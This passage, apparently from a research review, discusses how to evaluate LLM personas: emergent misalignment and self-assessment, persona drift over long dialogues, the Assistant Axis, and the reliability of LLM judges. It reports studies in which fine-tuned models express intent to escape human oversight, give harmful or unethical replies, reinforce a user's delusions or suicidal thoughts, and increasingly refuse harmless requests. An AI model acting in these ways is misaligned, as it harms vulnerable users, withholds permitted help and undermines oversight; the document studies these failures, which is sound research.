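Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion about self-reports. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by training on correct answers or secure code. They measured harm in written replies, again keeping the worst of ten. They also gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, and asked them to assess themselves. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse.

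| Model | Written replies | Scenario choices | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, false trivia | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, false trivia then corrected | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The columns measure different things, so the pattern across models is more informative than comparing scores between columns. Scenario choices made the full-size trivia model look extremely misaligned and the insecure-code model look barely misaligned, so this format can err in either direction.

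The corrected nano model, the smallest of the three sizes, gave the most worrying result. Its choices and self-assessment had almost returned to normal, but its worst replies were nearly as harmful as before. Counting only the worst reply raises the score, but the original nano model scored only 0.07 by the same method. Scenario choices are closer to conduct than answers about what the model is like, so this is somewhat better evidence that multiple-choice tests can miss a persona. The evidence is still imperfect because the scenarios and the written questions covered different subjects.

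Across all 15 models, however, scenario choices had a rank correlation of 0.90 with written harm, and self-assessment correlated with it at 0.79. The closed questions were good at distinguishing badly misaligned models from original ones, which accounts for some of the high correlations. They were less dependable for models in between, which are the ones evaluators most need help with.

### Differences between self-assessment formats

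Vaugrante and colleagues obtained the self-assessment scores in four ways. The models chose between two words such as "good" and "evil", placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, or rated a statement about themselves from 1 to 5. In the fourth format, the prompt set a rule, for example that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German. The researchers then asked an unrelated question and checked which language the model used.

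All four formats covered the same subject, but the results differed. The trivia models appeared strongly misaligned when choosing between words and least misaligned when giving a number. Fine-tuning raised the combined score in every model, but an evaluator who used only the numerical scale would have underestimated the change.

How the researchers scored unusable answers may explain some of the difference. They dropped replies without a number from the numerical test, but gave ambiguous replies in the word and language tests a neutral score of 0.5. Code models often produced irrelevant text, such as programming instructions, so a middling self-assessment from one of them may partly reflect replies that were not self-descriptions. The same may be true of the insecure-code model in the study by Weckauff and colleagues, which used the same self-assessment method.

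Vaugrante and colleagues had started with open questions, such as what intentions the model would have without any guidelines. Some answers were explicit, such as one code model's stated intention to escape human oversight and gain unrestricted access to data and infrastructure. But many others were ambiguous or random, and the researchers switched to closed questions because the answers were hard to classify. This made the scores easier to compare but left out the free-form self-descriptions that could have shown whether the answer format mattered.

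### Comparing formats on the same prompts

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, provide a comparison that leaves self-description out. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. For each of nine test prompts, they had one aligned and one misaligned response, both written earlier by the medical model. They measured preference as:

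S = q(misaligned) − q(aligned)

Here q is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the response. A positive S means the model favours the misaligned response on this measure. The researchers also sampled 16 replies from each model to each of the same prompts, and an LLM judge identified those that were both misaligned and coherent.

| Training data | Average preference, S | Misaligned written replies |
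|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

Judged only by the sign of S, the medical and sports models would be classed as slightly aligned, yet about four in ten of their own replies were misaligned. The two measures do not strictly contradict each other, because a model without a clear preference could plausibly write either kind of reply. But S cannot be converted into a rate of harmful replies, as Haseeb and Tahir point out. For two responses of 100 tokens each, even a per-token difference of 0.022 would make one about nine times as probable as the other.

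The preference measure was more informative when the fine-tuned model was compared with the original. On ten other prompts, fine-tuning increased S by about 0.29 in all three models, and nine of the ten pairs moved towards the misaligned response. As with the self-assessment scores, evaluators could see the new persona from this comparison even where the score alone looked unremarkable.

This is closer to a fair comparison of formats than asking models to choose between descriptions of AI systems, because the prompts and the subject stay the same. But the models never saw a list of options or chose a letter, and the scoring still differed. The test also used only nine prompts, and the financial and sports models had to evaluate another model's wording.

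A larger comparison should be possible with EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built to measure eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Its software can score free-form replies, or it can present an aligned and a misaligned answer as options A and B and compare the probabilities of the two letters. It can also compare the probabilities of complete responses, as Haseeb and Tahir did, or of the first tokens at which two answers diverge. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets but report only the free-form results. Running the A/B mode on the same 104 fine-tuned models would show how often the two formats disagree, although the more probable letter may not match the answer that a model would write.

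Free-form tests can also miss a persona if they ask too few questions. On eight open questions that are standard in this research, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00. On EMERGE's larger set of prompts, the same training increased discriminatory answers by 18% of the largest possible increase. Models trained on wrong mathematics also scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but their deception score rose by 31% of the largest possible increase.

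## What open-ended tasks and long conversations reveal

Free-form tests range from a single short post to a conversation of a hundred rounds. A persona may be obvious in an essay but undetectable in a chat about music. It may also stay consistent through ten questions about itself, then fade once the user starts asking for recipes.

### One persona in five tasks

Reusens and colleagues tested 44 personas on the same five tasks. Each persona was one line, such as "You are a character who is happy". Two personas described a mood, six an occupation, four a political position and 32 a combination of Big Five traits. Five open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered eight open questions. In the fifth task, a very small model replied to each of those answers, and the model playing the persona then wrote a second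 answer.

The table shows how much the labels for the assigned characteristic varied in three of the models, averaged over all five tasks. An entropy of 0 means every response got the same label.

| Assigned persona | Qwen-2.5 32B | Ministral-8B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Occupation | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Personality | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Politics | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

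These models were most consistent when playing a mood and least consistent when playing a political position. When they played a personality, their consistency depended on the trait. They had particular trouble being antagonistic or careless. This fits the social desirability bias that Salecha and colleagues found in questionnaires, and suggests that the bias affects ordinary writing too.

The personas also showed traits that nobody had assigned. In the Qwen model, the sad persona seemed more introverted and less conscientious than the happy one, and every occupational persona except the economist seemed extroverted. An accountant persona might therefore seem introverted even if its description doesn't mention introversion. To find out what the trait description adds, the evaluator would also need to test a persona described only as an accountant.

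The task strongly affected consistency, with labels varying more in both kinds of chat than in questionnaires, essays and posts. In the chats, assigned characteristics were not significantly more consistent than unassigned ones, so Reusens and colleagues urge caution about relying on personas in conversation.

The advice is sensible, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Unsure labels count as random guesses, so a right-wing persona that describes its taste in music without mentioning politics lowers the consistency score, even though it has not contradicted itself. The researchers read some of these answers and confirmed that they did not express the persona's politics. This is a problem for someone who needs a recognisably right-wing character, but it does not show that the persona is unstable.

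The scoring also favours questionnaires. The researchers add up the ratings for a trait and turn the total into one label per run, whereas each post or chat reply gets its own label. Suppose the accountant gives the introverted answer 70% of the time, whatever the format. Her individual posts would have an entropy of about 0.88. But a majority of nine questionnaire items would be introverted in about 90% of runs, giving an entropy of about 0.47. She would look much more consistent on the questionnaire even though her behaviour was the same.

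Consistency was slightly higher in the two-reply chats than in the single replies. Reusens and colleagues suggest that a follow-up gives the model more room to express its persona. The judge also read both replies together, so it had more evidence. Two replies are too few to show whether a persona lasts.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

One label for a whole essay can hide a sentence that is badly out of character. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, therefore score every sentence separately. GPT-4o rates each sentence from 1 to 5 on the assigned trait, and the researchers drop sentences that reveal nothing about it. Ratings below 2.33 count as low, those from 3.67 upwards as high, and the rest as neutral. On this scale, their three measures simplify to:

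accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[s_i is in the target range]

internal consistency = 1 − SD / 2

retest consistency = 1 − D / 2

In these formulas, n is the number of rated sentences, s_i is the rating of sentence i, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. SD is the standard deviation of the ratings within one response. D is the average earth mover's distance between repeated responses to the same prompt, where the distance is the smallest average change in ratings that would turn one response's set of ratings into the other's. Accuracy and internal consistency range from 0 to 1, and retest consistency ranges from −1 to 1.

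Suppose the accountant writes two ten-sentence essays about her weekend. The first describes only quiet activities. The second describes even quieter ones, except for one sentence in which she dances on a table with forty strangers.

| Essay | Extraversion ratings | Average | Accuracy | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | six 1s, four 2s | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Second | nine 1s, one 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

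Both essays have the same average rating, well inside the introverted range, so the average doesn't reveal the dancing. Accuracy drops a little, and internal consistency drops a lot. Turning one set of ratings into the other requires moving three sentences by one point and one sentence by three, an average of 0.6 points per sentence, so retest consistency is 0.7.

Shin and colleagues tested 12 models on 15 personas, one for each level (high, neutral and low) of each Big Five trait. Each model wrote 30 responses per persona for each task. The tasks were essays, social media posts and interview questions adapted from a questionnaire. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, with three individual personas below the group averages. The researchers reversed neuroticism so that a high score means emotionally stable, which puts every "high" persona at the end of the scale that people tend to prefer.

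| Persona | Interview | Essay | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (average of five) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral (average of five) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low (average of five) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Introverted | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Disagreeable | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Careless | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

A reserved, blunt accountant would probably still come across as reserved in a post, but much less blunt. An evaluator who had only interviewed her would expect to see both traits. The careless persona's posts scored 0.74 on internal consistency but 0.15 on accuracy, so GPT-4o was writing as a fairly consistent character that differed from the assigned one.

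The decline from interviews to posts may come partly from the questions, since an interview question such as "Do you have a rich vocabulary?" is directly about the trait, while a post's topic may not be. Length is a less likely cause. GPT-4o's posts averaged 24 sentences and its interview answers fewer than six, but across the study the number of sentences was only weakly related to any of the three measures.

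Sentence-level accuracy correlated at 0.91 with the older method of scoring the whole response, so the whole-response score usually gives a fair idea of accuracy. It was most misleading for some low-level personas, whose responses scored high overall but contained sentences that contradicted the character. Internal consistency correlated at only 0.40 or less with the older measures, so it adds more new information. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3, are now old, and newer ones may well have fewer lapses.

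Neutral personas raise a harder problem, because a sentence-level score penalises a character for showing both sides of a trait, even where the description calls for both. Shin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be neither extroverted nor introverted and to write about its day. One essay was bland throughout and got full marks. In another, the writer loved a morning with friends, suddenly wanted to be alone, then went out again and half regretted it. This essay scored 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for internal consistency, because every sentence leaned towards either extraversion or introversion. Yet many people in the middle of the extraversion scale also enjoy company and then tire of it.

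### What a second turn adds

In a conversation, each reply depends on everything that came before, including the model's own earlier words. If the accountant has said that she hates parties, the model's later replies may stay consistent with that view. An early lapse can also carry forward. History can therefore help or harm consistency, as it did in PERSIST, where seeing earlier ratings made the largest models' ratings more stable and the smaller models' less stable.

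The other speaker also influences how the model plays its persona. A client may tease the accountant about her manner, flatter her, confide in her or ask the same question for the third time. An ordinary questionnaire doesn't apply this kind of pressure.

The tasks themselves can also pull a model out of character. A model playing a curt accountant has still been trained as an assistant to give full and friendly answers, so it may answer a client's spreadsheet question that way. After twenty such requests, most of the conversation is ordinary assistance, and the persona description is a few lines at the top.

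Any of these could cause persona drift, the gradual movement away from the starting persona. Researchers have studied them with quite different designs.

### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues focused on conversation length and competing tasks. They prepared the user's messages in advance, as two lists of 102 messages. The persona-directed list is an interview written by GPT-4o, with questions such as "How do you typically spend your weekends?" The goal-oriented list consists of real user queries to language models, including requests for a shortbread recipe and a four-day trip to Lyon. Each model answered both lists in two orders, as each of the eight fictional characters and with no character, which gave 36 dialogues per model.

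The researchers also tested how the preceding dialogue affected answers to standard tests. Holding a new hundred-round dialogue for every test question would have been impractical, so they reused the finished ones, cut off after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 or 102 rounds. In this method, which they call dialogue conditioning, they added every test question to each portion as the user's next message. Each question starts from an untouched copy of the dialogue, so earlier test answers can't influence later ones, as they would if an evaluator asked all the questions during a single conversation.

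The judge's ratings of knowledge, style and staying in character, which were mostly within a point of a human reader's, all fell over the course of the dialogues. They fell more steeply in goal-oriented dialogues. This is weak evidence on its own, because a task such as giving a shortbread recipe offers a vampire character little opportunity to mention his past. The personality interview is more convincing because it used the same questions after both kinds of dialogue, and the characters again drifted further after goal-oriented ones. But when the researchers asked about the character's own life and expertise, answers got worse by about the same amount after either kind of dialogue.

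Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters moved away from their descriptions and towards the model's default persona during a dialogue. Suppose the accountant's reference score for extraversion is 1 and the same model with no character scores 4. She would fit this pattern if she scored 1.5 at the start and 3 at the end. The change appeared in both the characters' Big Five scores and their wording. The researchers used software to find sets of words that distinguished a character's answers from the default model's, such as "Gaston" together with "fights", and it found 41% fewer of them after a full dialogue.

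The models drifted even though the persona description was still in their context. The longest dialogue for each model was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within the context limit. The researchers suggest that the description's influence weakens as the dialogue grows. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest had significant gaps between the first round and the last.

The design barely tests the effect of pressure from the other speaker, because the prepared messages never respond to what the model has written. The goal-oriented list also jumps between unrelated subjects, from dog breeds to the shape of the earth, as few real conversations would. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mention these shifts as a possible reason why the quality of general answers also fell late in the goal-oriented dialogues. The shifts could also have contributed to the loss of character.

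### Questions that build on earlier answers

Kim and colleagues base their framework on a declassified CIA report about how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities: they asked connected questions about a person's life, confronted the person with outside facts, and had them recount the same events again. In the framework, GPT-5 writes follow-up questions one at a time, each based on what the persona has already said. If an accountant persona mentions a qualification, GPT-5 might next ask where she took the exam, and later ask how she could have been working in another city that year.

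A chain like this can expose contradictions that no two answers reveal by themselves. One persona named its current spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then said they had married in 2018. Comparing only the name with the wedding date would not have revealed a problem.

External consistency is the part of the framework that checks personas against the world. A second model picks out claims that a web search could settle, such as whether an institution exists or offers a certain degree. GPT-5 searches for evidence and asks the persona to confirm that it meant the same institution. The score is then:

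external consistency = 2pc / (p + c)

Here c is coverage, the share of turns that contain at least one checkable claim, and p is the average share of confirmed claims that the evidence does not refute. If the accountant makes checkable claims in 40% of her turns and 95% of those claims are not refuted, her score is only 0.56, so a model cannot get a high score by being vague.

On this measure, the personas from Character.ai scored higher than people did, at 0.71 against 0.66. They were less accurate (79% of their claims held up, compared with 95% for people), but they made checkable claims in more of their turns (66%, compared with 51%). The comparison is a little unfair because Kim and colleagues chose Character.ai personas based on well-documented public figures, and a web search can find more about famous people than about the 63 volunteers, who were recruited through personal contacts.

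On the same tests, a model that Abdulhai and colleagues had fine-tuned to be more consistent almost never contradicted itself (0.96), but it gave a substantive answer only 20% of the time, often replying with something irrelevant. Its internal consistency was just 0.31. A model trained for particular kinds of conversation may be unprepared for questions about its year of birth, so the training may still have achieved its own purpose. But the results show that avoiding contradictions in one kind of conversation may be weak evidence of how a model will perform in another.

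To test whether the long conversation caused the instability, Kim and colleagues also repeated the ten basic questions in a new session. Character.ai personas matched 55% of their earlier answers, slightly more than the 46% they matched within the original session, so the conversation exposed an instability they already had. Twin 2K 500 showed the opposite pattern, matching 95% of answers within a session and 79% across sessions. Its consistency within a session probably came partly from having its earlier answers available in the conversation. With only ten personas per system, small differences between these figures mean little.

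### Drift in the default persona

An assigned character drifts towards the default persona, but the default persona can also drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as the ordinary assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is in its usual assistant mode.

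The researchers then set up conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 conversations on each subject. Three frontier models took turns playing the user, and the tested models had no persona instructions. The tested models' activations stayed in the assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

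Messages such as disclosures of distress, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and accusations that it was only performing were associated with this movement. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the model in assistant mode. The content of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If so, "drift" may be a misleading name for some of this movement, because the model would be reacting to each message instead of gradually moving away. But their analysis did not test how well the previous position predicted the next one, and messages late in a conversation depend on everything before them.

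One of their case studies resembles the results with fictional characters. When they told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, its activations left the assistant's range and it consistently gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to that range, and Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the attempts. Everyday tasks seem to move a model towards its default persona, whatever persona it starts with, which would explain why the characters in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues faded faster in goal-oriented dialogues.

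A change in activations matters to users only if the replies change too. To test whether they do, Lu and colleagues had models answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then gave them a harmful request. The further the first reply was from assistant mode, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance didn't fully predict harm, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.

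Other case studies show that models can also fail when they aren't given a role. Qwen eventually told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were a pioneer, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same messages but kept the activations within their normal range, Qwen was more measured, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. This is good evidence that the position on the axis helps to cause the behaviour, though the researchers also used these cases to check their chosen settings. The cases don't show how common such failures are, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning.

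### Whether conversation is more realistic

No person talked with the model in the main experiments of these four studies, even though the usual argument for testing personas in conversation is that people encounter them there.

| Study | Source of the user's messages | Do they respond to the model? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusens and colleagues | A fixed question, then a very small model | Once | Two replies |
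| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | An interview by GPT-4o, or real queries | No | 102 rounds |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5 as interrogator, plus fixed questions | Mostly | 50 questions, then ten repeats |
| Lu and colleagues | Three frontier models playing users | Yes | Up to 15 turns |

A simulated user can distort the result. If a model plays a distressed client and becomes more dramatic with every turn, the model playing the accountant may drift in response, and evaluators will then blame the wrong model. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three different models as users and having a person check that the transcripts seemed natural. Agreement among the three makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model explains the result, but they may share habits, such as pursuing the assigned subject more persistently than a person would. The researchers say that a study with human users would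 help.

When every model receives the same prepared messages, a difference between two models can't come from the user. But the conversation stops making sense as soon as an answer calls for a reaction. If a model playing an accountant announces that she is resigning, the client's next message may still ask about dog breeds. Users who respond to what the model says keep the conversation coherent, but then a difference between models may come from the user, because a curt model and a warm one will soon be in different conversations.

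Test conversations can also be unrealistically long. The 102-round dialogues are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose this length partly as a stress test, and they also tested at earlier rounds, which cover more typical conversations. For most uses, a decline by round 11 matters more than one that appears only at round 90. Interrogating a persona about its life is also unusual, since a client would hardly ask the accountant 40 connected personal questions. Such questioning is a reasonable test for a simulated survey respondent, whose answers have to fit together, but it is less relevant for a tutor.

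The choice of topic may matter most. Lu and colleagues could have reported a stable default persona if they had tested the same models only on coding, or an alarming one if they had tested them only on therapy. They made the four subjects equally common, which is useful for comparing them but doesn't show what happens with a company's average user. A company whose customers mostly ask for code would see much less movement overall, but might still have a serious problem with the few who don't.

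A simulated conversation is more realistic than a questionnaire in some respects, because the model writes in its own words, works from the conversation so far and may have a task to do. It is still artificial, and its results apply best to users and subjects like those it includes.

### Adaptation and inconsistency

Even with real users, a change in a persona's behaviour is not always a fault. Suppose a model is playing a blunt accountant, and a client tells her that his wife has died and he can't find her tax papers. If the accountant replies more gently than usual, a judge may record a lapse in her bluntness, though most people would think worse of her if she had not changed. Kim and colleagues leave speaking style out of their definition of consistency for a similar reason.

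The same objection applies to drift along the Assistant Axis. A model that comforts someone may need to sound less like a consultant, and researchers have to read the transcripts, not just measure activations, to distinguish sympathy from encouraging a delusion. In the case studies, the replies were plainly harmful. For the 100 ordinary conversations on each subject, the averages show that the models left assistant mode, but not how often that made their replies worse.

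One way to separate the two is to see whether the change outlasts its cause. If the accountant is gentle with the grieving client but curt again when another client asks about invoices, she has adapted. If she stays gentle, something has carried over that should not have. Dialogue conditioning comes close to this check. The model gets the same neutral questions after different amounts of dialogue, so a change in its answers can't be a reaction to the question. Lu and colleagues measured the replies to the messages in the conversation itself, so their main results combine fitting reactions with whatever carried over.

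Staying in character is sometimes the wrong behavior. At the start of a dialogue, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about the most painful way to kill someone with suggestions in the vampire's voice. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused outright. The refusal counts as a loss on a fidelity scale, but it is a clear improvement for anyone running the service. More generally, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the characters were at first more willing than the default model to answer harmful questions, but became less willing as the dialogues went on.

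The drift also had drawbacks. Refusals of harmless requests became more common as the persona-directed dialogues went on. The same model, playing a witch, was willing at the start to discuss how to stage a massacre for a television programme, but refused after 102 rounds. A return to the default persona alone doesn't explain this, because the characters refused more harmless requests than the default model from the start. The researchers also give the example of a tutor who is supposed to teach by asking questions. If it slips back into explaining the answers, everything it writes may be true and safe, but the student loses the teaching method the persona was meant to provide.

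## How reliably free-form answers can be judged

Nearly every free-form result depends on a judge, usually an LLM, to turn text into numbers. A poor judge can score a steady persona as erratic or miss that a persona has weakened, so evaluators need to know how reliable the judge is. Rating scales avoid this problem because they use a fixed scoring key.

### From text to score

Suppose a client asks the accountant whether he can deduct a family holiday, and she replies, "No. It's a holiday." To score this reply, a judge needs a rubric that defines each score. Li and colleagues use a general rubric that runs from 1 (clearly inconsistent with the profile) to 5 (clearly consistent). Luz de Araujo and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each Big Five trait. The one for extraversion describes six facets, such as gregariousness and excitement seeking, and runs from "strongly introverted" to "strongly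 extroverted".

The general rubric leaves the judge to decide what consistency involves. The trait rubric is more specific, but it measures only how extraverted a reply is, so the evaluator still has to compare the result with the character's profile. Some judges also became noticeably better or worse at picking out in-character replies when Li and colleagues changed their rubric from five points to seven.

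The evaluator also decides what the judge sees. The accountant's reply looks rude without context and in character with her persona description, but it would look cruel if the client had just mentioned his wife's death. Contreras showed judges the full exchange and four worked examples. The judges rated statements that were randomly worded in positive or reversed form, so that a habit of agreeing would not raise every score.

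Luz de Araujo and colleagues used Selene Mini, a small open model trained for judging, to rate free-form answers. Contreras used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did not let any of them rate models from its own developer, because LLM judges tend to favour their own output.

Finally, the evaluator combines the scores. Averaging one judge's repeated scores for the same reply reduces random variation, and averaging across several judges reduces the effect of their individual biases. Scoring more replies makes the result depend less on which replies the model happened to write. Averaging does not remove an error that every judge makes on every reply.

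### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers use "reliable" for at least three properties of a judge. Self-consistency means the judge gives the same text the same score again. Agreement between judges means different models give it similar scores. Agreement with humans means the scores match those of human readers. Scores can have the first two properties and still be useless. Two judges that gave every reply a 4 would each be perfectly self-consistent and would agree perfectly with each other.

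*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared self-consistency with human agreement. GPT-2, a very small and old model, wrote 300 answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics and writing. Nine people rated the quality of each answer from 0 to 100. Two small open models then rated every answer three times with the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
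| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overrating (points) | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The model judges almost always gave the same scores when asked again, but those scores were only weakly related to the human ratings. The human raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between their ratings, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the weak relationship. Asking the judges more times wouldn't have fixed it either, because LLaMA would still have overrated the answers by about 23 points.

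This is weak evidence about persona judging, because both judges are small and rated general quality rather than character. But it shows that a high repeat rate is a poor indicator of whether a judge is right.

Agreement between judges is somewhat better evidence, because two different models are less likely to share a quirk. They can still share a bias, since developers train them on similar text in similar ways. In Contreras's study, agreement between the judges fell short of the preregistered target correlation of 0.65 on three of the five factors. The judges' mean scores for each model correlated with the human ones at 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.66), ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness.

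### Cohen's kappa

Evaluators often report how often a judge and a person give the same score. That figure is hard to interpret, because some matches would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching scores, and p_e is the share expected if each rater kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

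Suppose a person and an LLM judge rate 100 of the accountant's replies for style. Each gives half of them a 4 and the other half a 5, but independently of one another:

| | Judge gives 4 | Judge gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Person gives 5 | 25 | 25 |

The two raters' scores never differ by more than one point, and they match exactly on 50 of the 100 replies. The share of matches expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. An evaluator could truthfully report 100% agreement within one point, even though the judge's score can't be used to predict the person's.

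This matters for Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose evidence of persona drift depends on Selene Mini's scores. One of the researchers checked the judge by rating 50 items of each type:

| What they scored | Within one point | Exact match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the dialogues, from 1 to 5 | 94% | 64% | not reported |
| Big Five interview answers, from 1 to 5 | 88% | 62% | not reported |
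| Answers about the character's life (better of two) | – | 72% | 0.44 |
| Answers to general instructions (better of two) | – | 58% | 0.12 |
| Refusals, yes or no | – | 98% | 0.96 |

The first two rows are the most important for persona drift, but they have no kappa. If both raters had spread their dialogue scores evenly over the five points, 64% exact agreement would mean a kappa of 0.55. If nearly all the scores had been split evenly between 4 and 5, kappa would be about 0.28. Ordinary kappa can somewhat understate agreement on rating scales because it counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses.

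On general instructions, the judge and the researcher, given two options, matched on 29 of 50 items, when about 26 matches would be expected by chance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues explain that the two answers were often equally good or equally bad. That seems plausible, and it would mean the low agreement is largely not the judge's fault, but the resulting scores are just as noisy. Agreement on general instructions was much lower than their overall kappa of 0.65, which they describe as substantial agreement, would suggest.

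The drift results can hold despite considerable judging error. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of replies, and a judge that is always half a point too generous will still detect a fall between the first round and the last. An error that changes as the dialogue goes on would be more serious, and 50 ratings are too few to rule that out. There was also only one human rater, so a mismatch with the judge could be that person's mistake.

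Judges do much better when the text states the answer outright than when they must decide whether a reply sounds like a particular character. The result for refusals was near-perfect, and in the political experiment by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4's agree-or-disagree labels almost always matched human ones.

### Recognising who is speaking

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges can identify which character is speaking. They argue that a judge must be able to recognise a role before it can assess how well someone plays it.

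Each item is a short exchange from a novel, a screenplay or a series of educational videos. The judge knows who speaks first and has to identify the second speaker from four profiles, or five for the videos. For the novels and screenplays, the researchers selected three wrong profiles that closely resembled the right one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and most other models scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty students, half of them doing PhDs, averaged 90.8% on a sample of 50 items.

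These figures come from deliberately hard items. The researchers started with more than 110,000 exchanges and removed those with very short replies, along with every item for which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker a probability above 50%. That left 28,565 items. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this filter may bias the benchmark against models similar to Qwen-max, which itself scored 36.1%. The filter is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it means that Gemini's 68.8% is not an estimate of how often it would recognise a speaker in ordinary dialogue.

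The students also answered a different set of questions, made up of 50 items that DeepSeek-R1, another of the tested models, had confidently got wrong. Their score on the full benchmark could therefore be higher or lower than 90.8%. Zhou and colleagues consider the selection conservative because these items are hard for models, but items that are hard for a model can be easy for people. Only two of the 50 items came from the videos, and three from the screenplays.

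Some items also appear to be faulty. One published example lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate options. Another marks Tywin Lannister, from *A Storm of Swords*, as the correct speaker, although the researchers' own explanation supports Tyrion. The second error may be a slip in the paper, and a few examples can't show how common such errors are. But removing the items that a strong model answers easily tends to raise the share of mislabelled items among those that remain.

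The models are also old now. The 68.8% score came from a March 2025 version of Gemini, and all the other models date from 2025 or earlier. Models trained to reason did clearly better than ordinary ones. For example, QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Current models would probably narrow the gap with people, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

Even a fair and current version of PersonaEval would measure how well a judge identifies speakers, rather than how well it rates persona fidelity. In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the next speaker tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Most readers would infer that the speaker is Ron. A later version of Gemini chose Hermione, partly because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. That answer was wrong, but it relied partly on the speaker's manner, which a fidelity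 judge needs to consider. A fidelity judge is also normally told who is supposed to be speaking. A poor score on PersonaEval is therefore a reason to check a judge, but it doesn't show how often the judge will misrate a persona.

The study is more directly useful on how to improve judges. Taking a majority vote over three or five answers made almost no difference, which fits Tiwari's finding that a judge can repeat the same mistake. Worked examples helped a little, and most of the gain came from the first few. Two models that ByteDance fine-tuned for role-play were worse judges than the original models, so a model that is good at playing characters isn't necessarily good at judging them.

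### Splitting the judgement into three

One response to unreliable judges is to ask them narrower questions. PRISM, a framework by Li and colleagues, scores how a reply frames the task, treats the other person and uses language. The judge compares three descriptions for each. If the persona is highly agreeable, the options for how it treats the other person are warm and accommodating, mixed or hard to read, and blunt or hard-edged. For the blunt accountant, the order would be reversed.

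PRISM shuffles the options and reads the probability the judge assigns to each option's label, rather than having the judge write down a choice. Evaluators do the same with answer letters in multiple-choice tests. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

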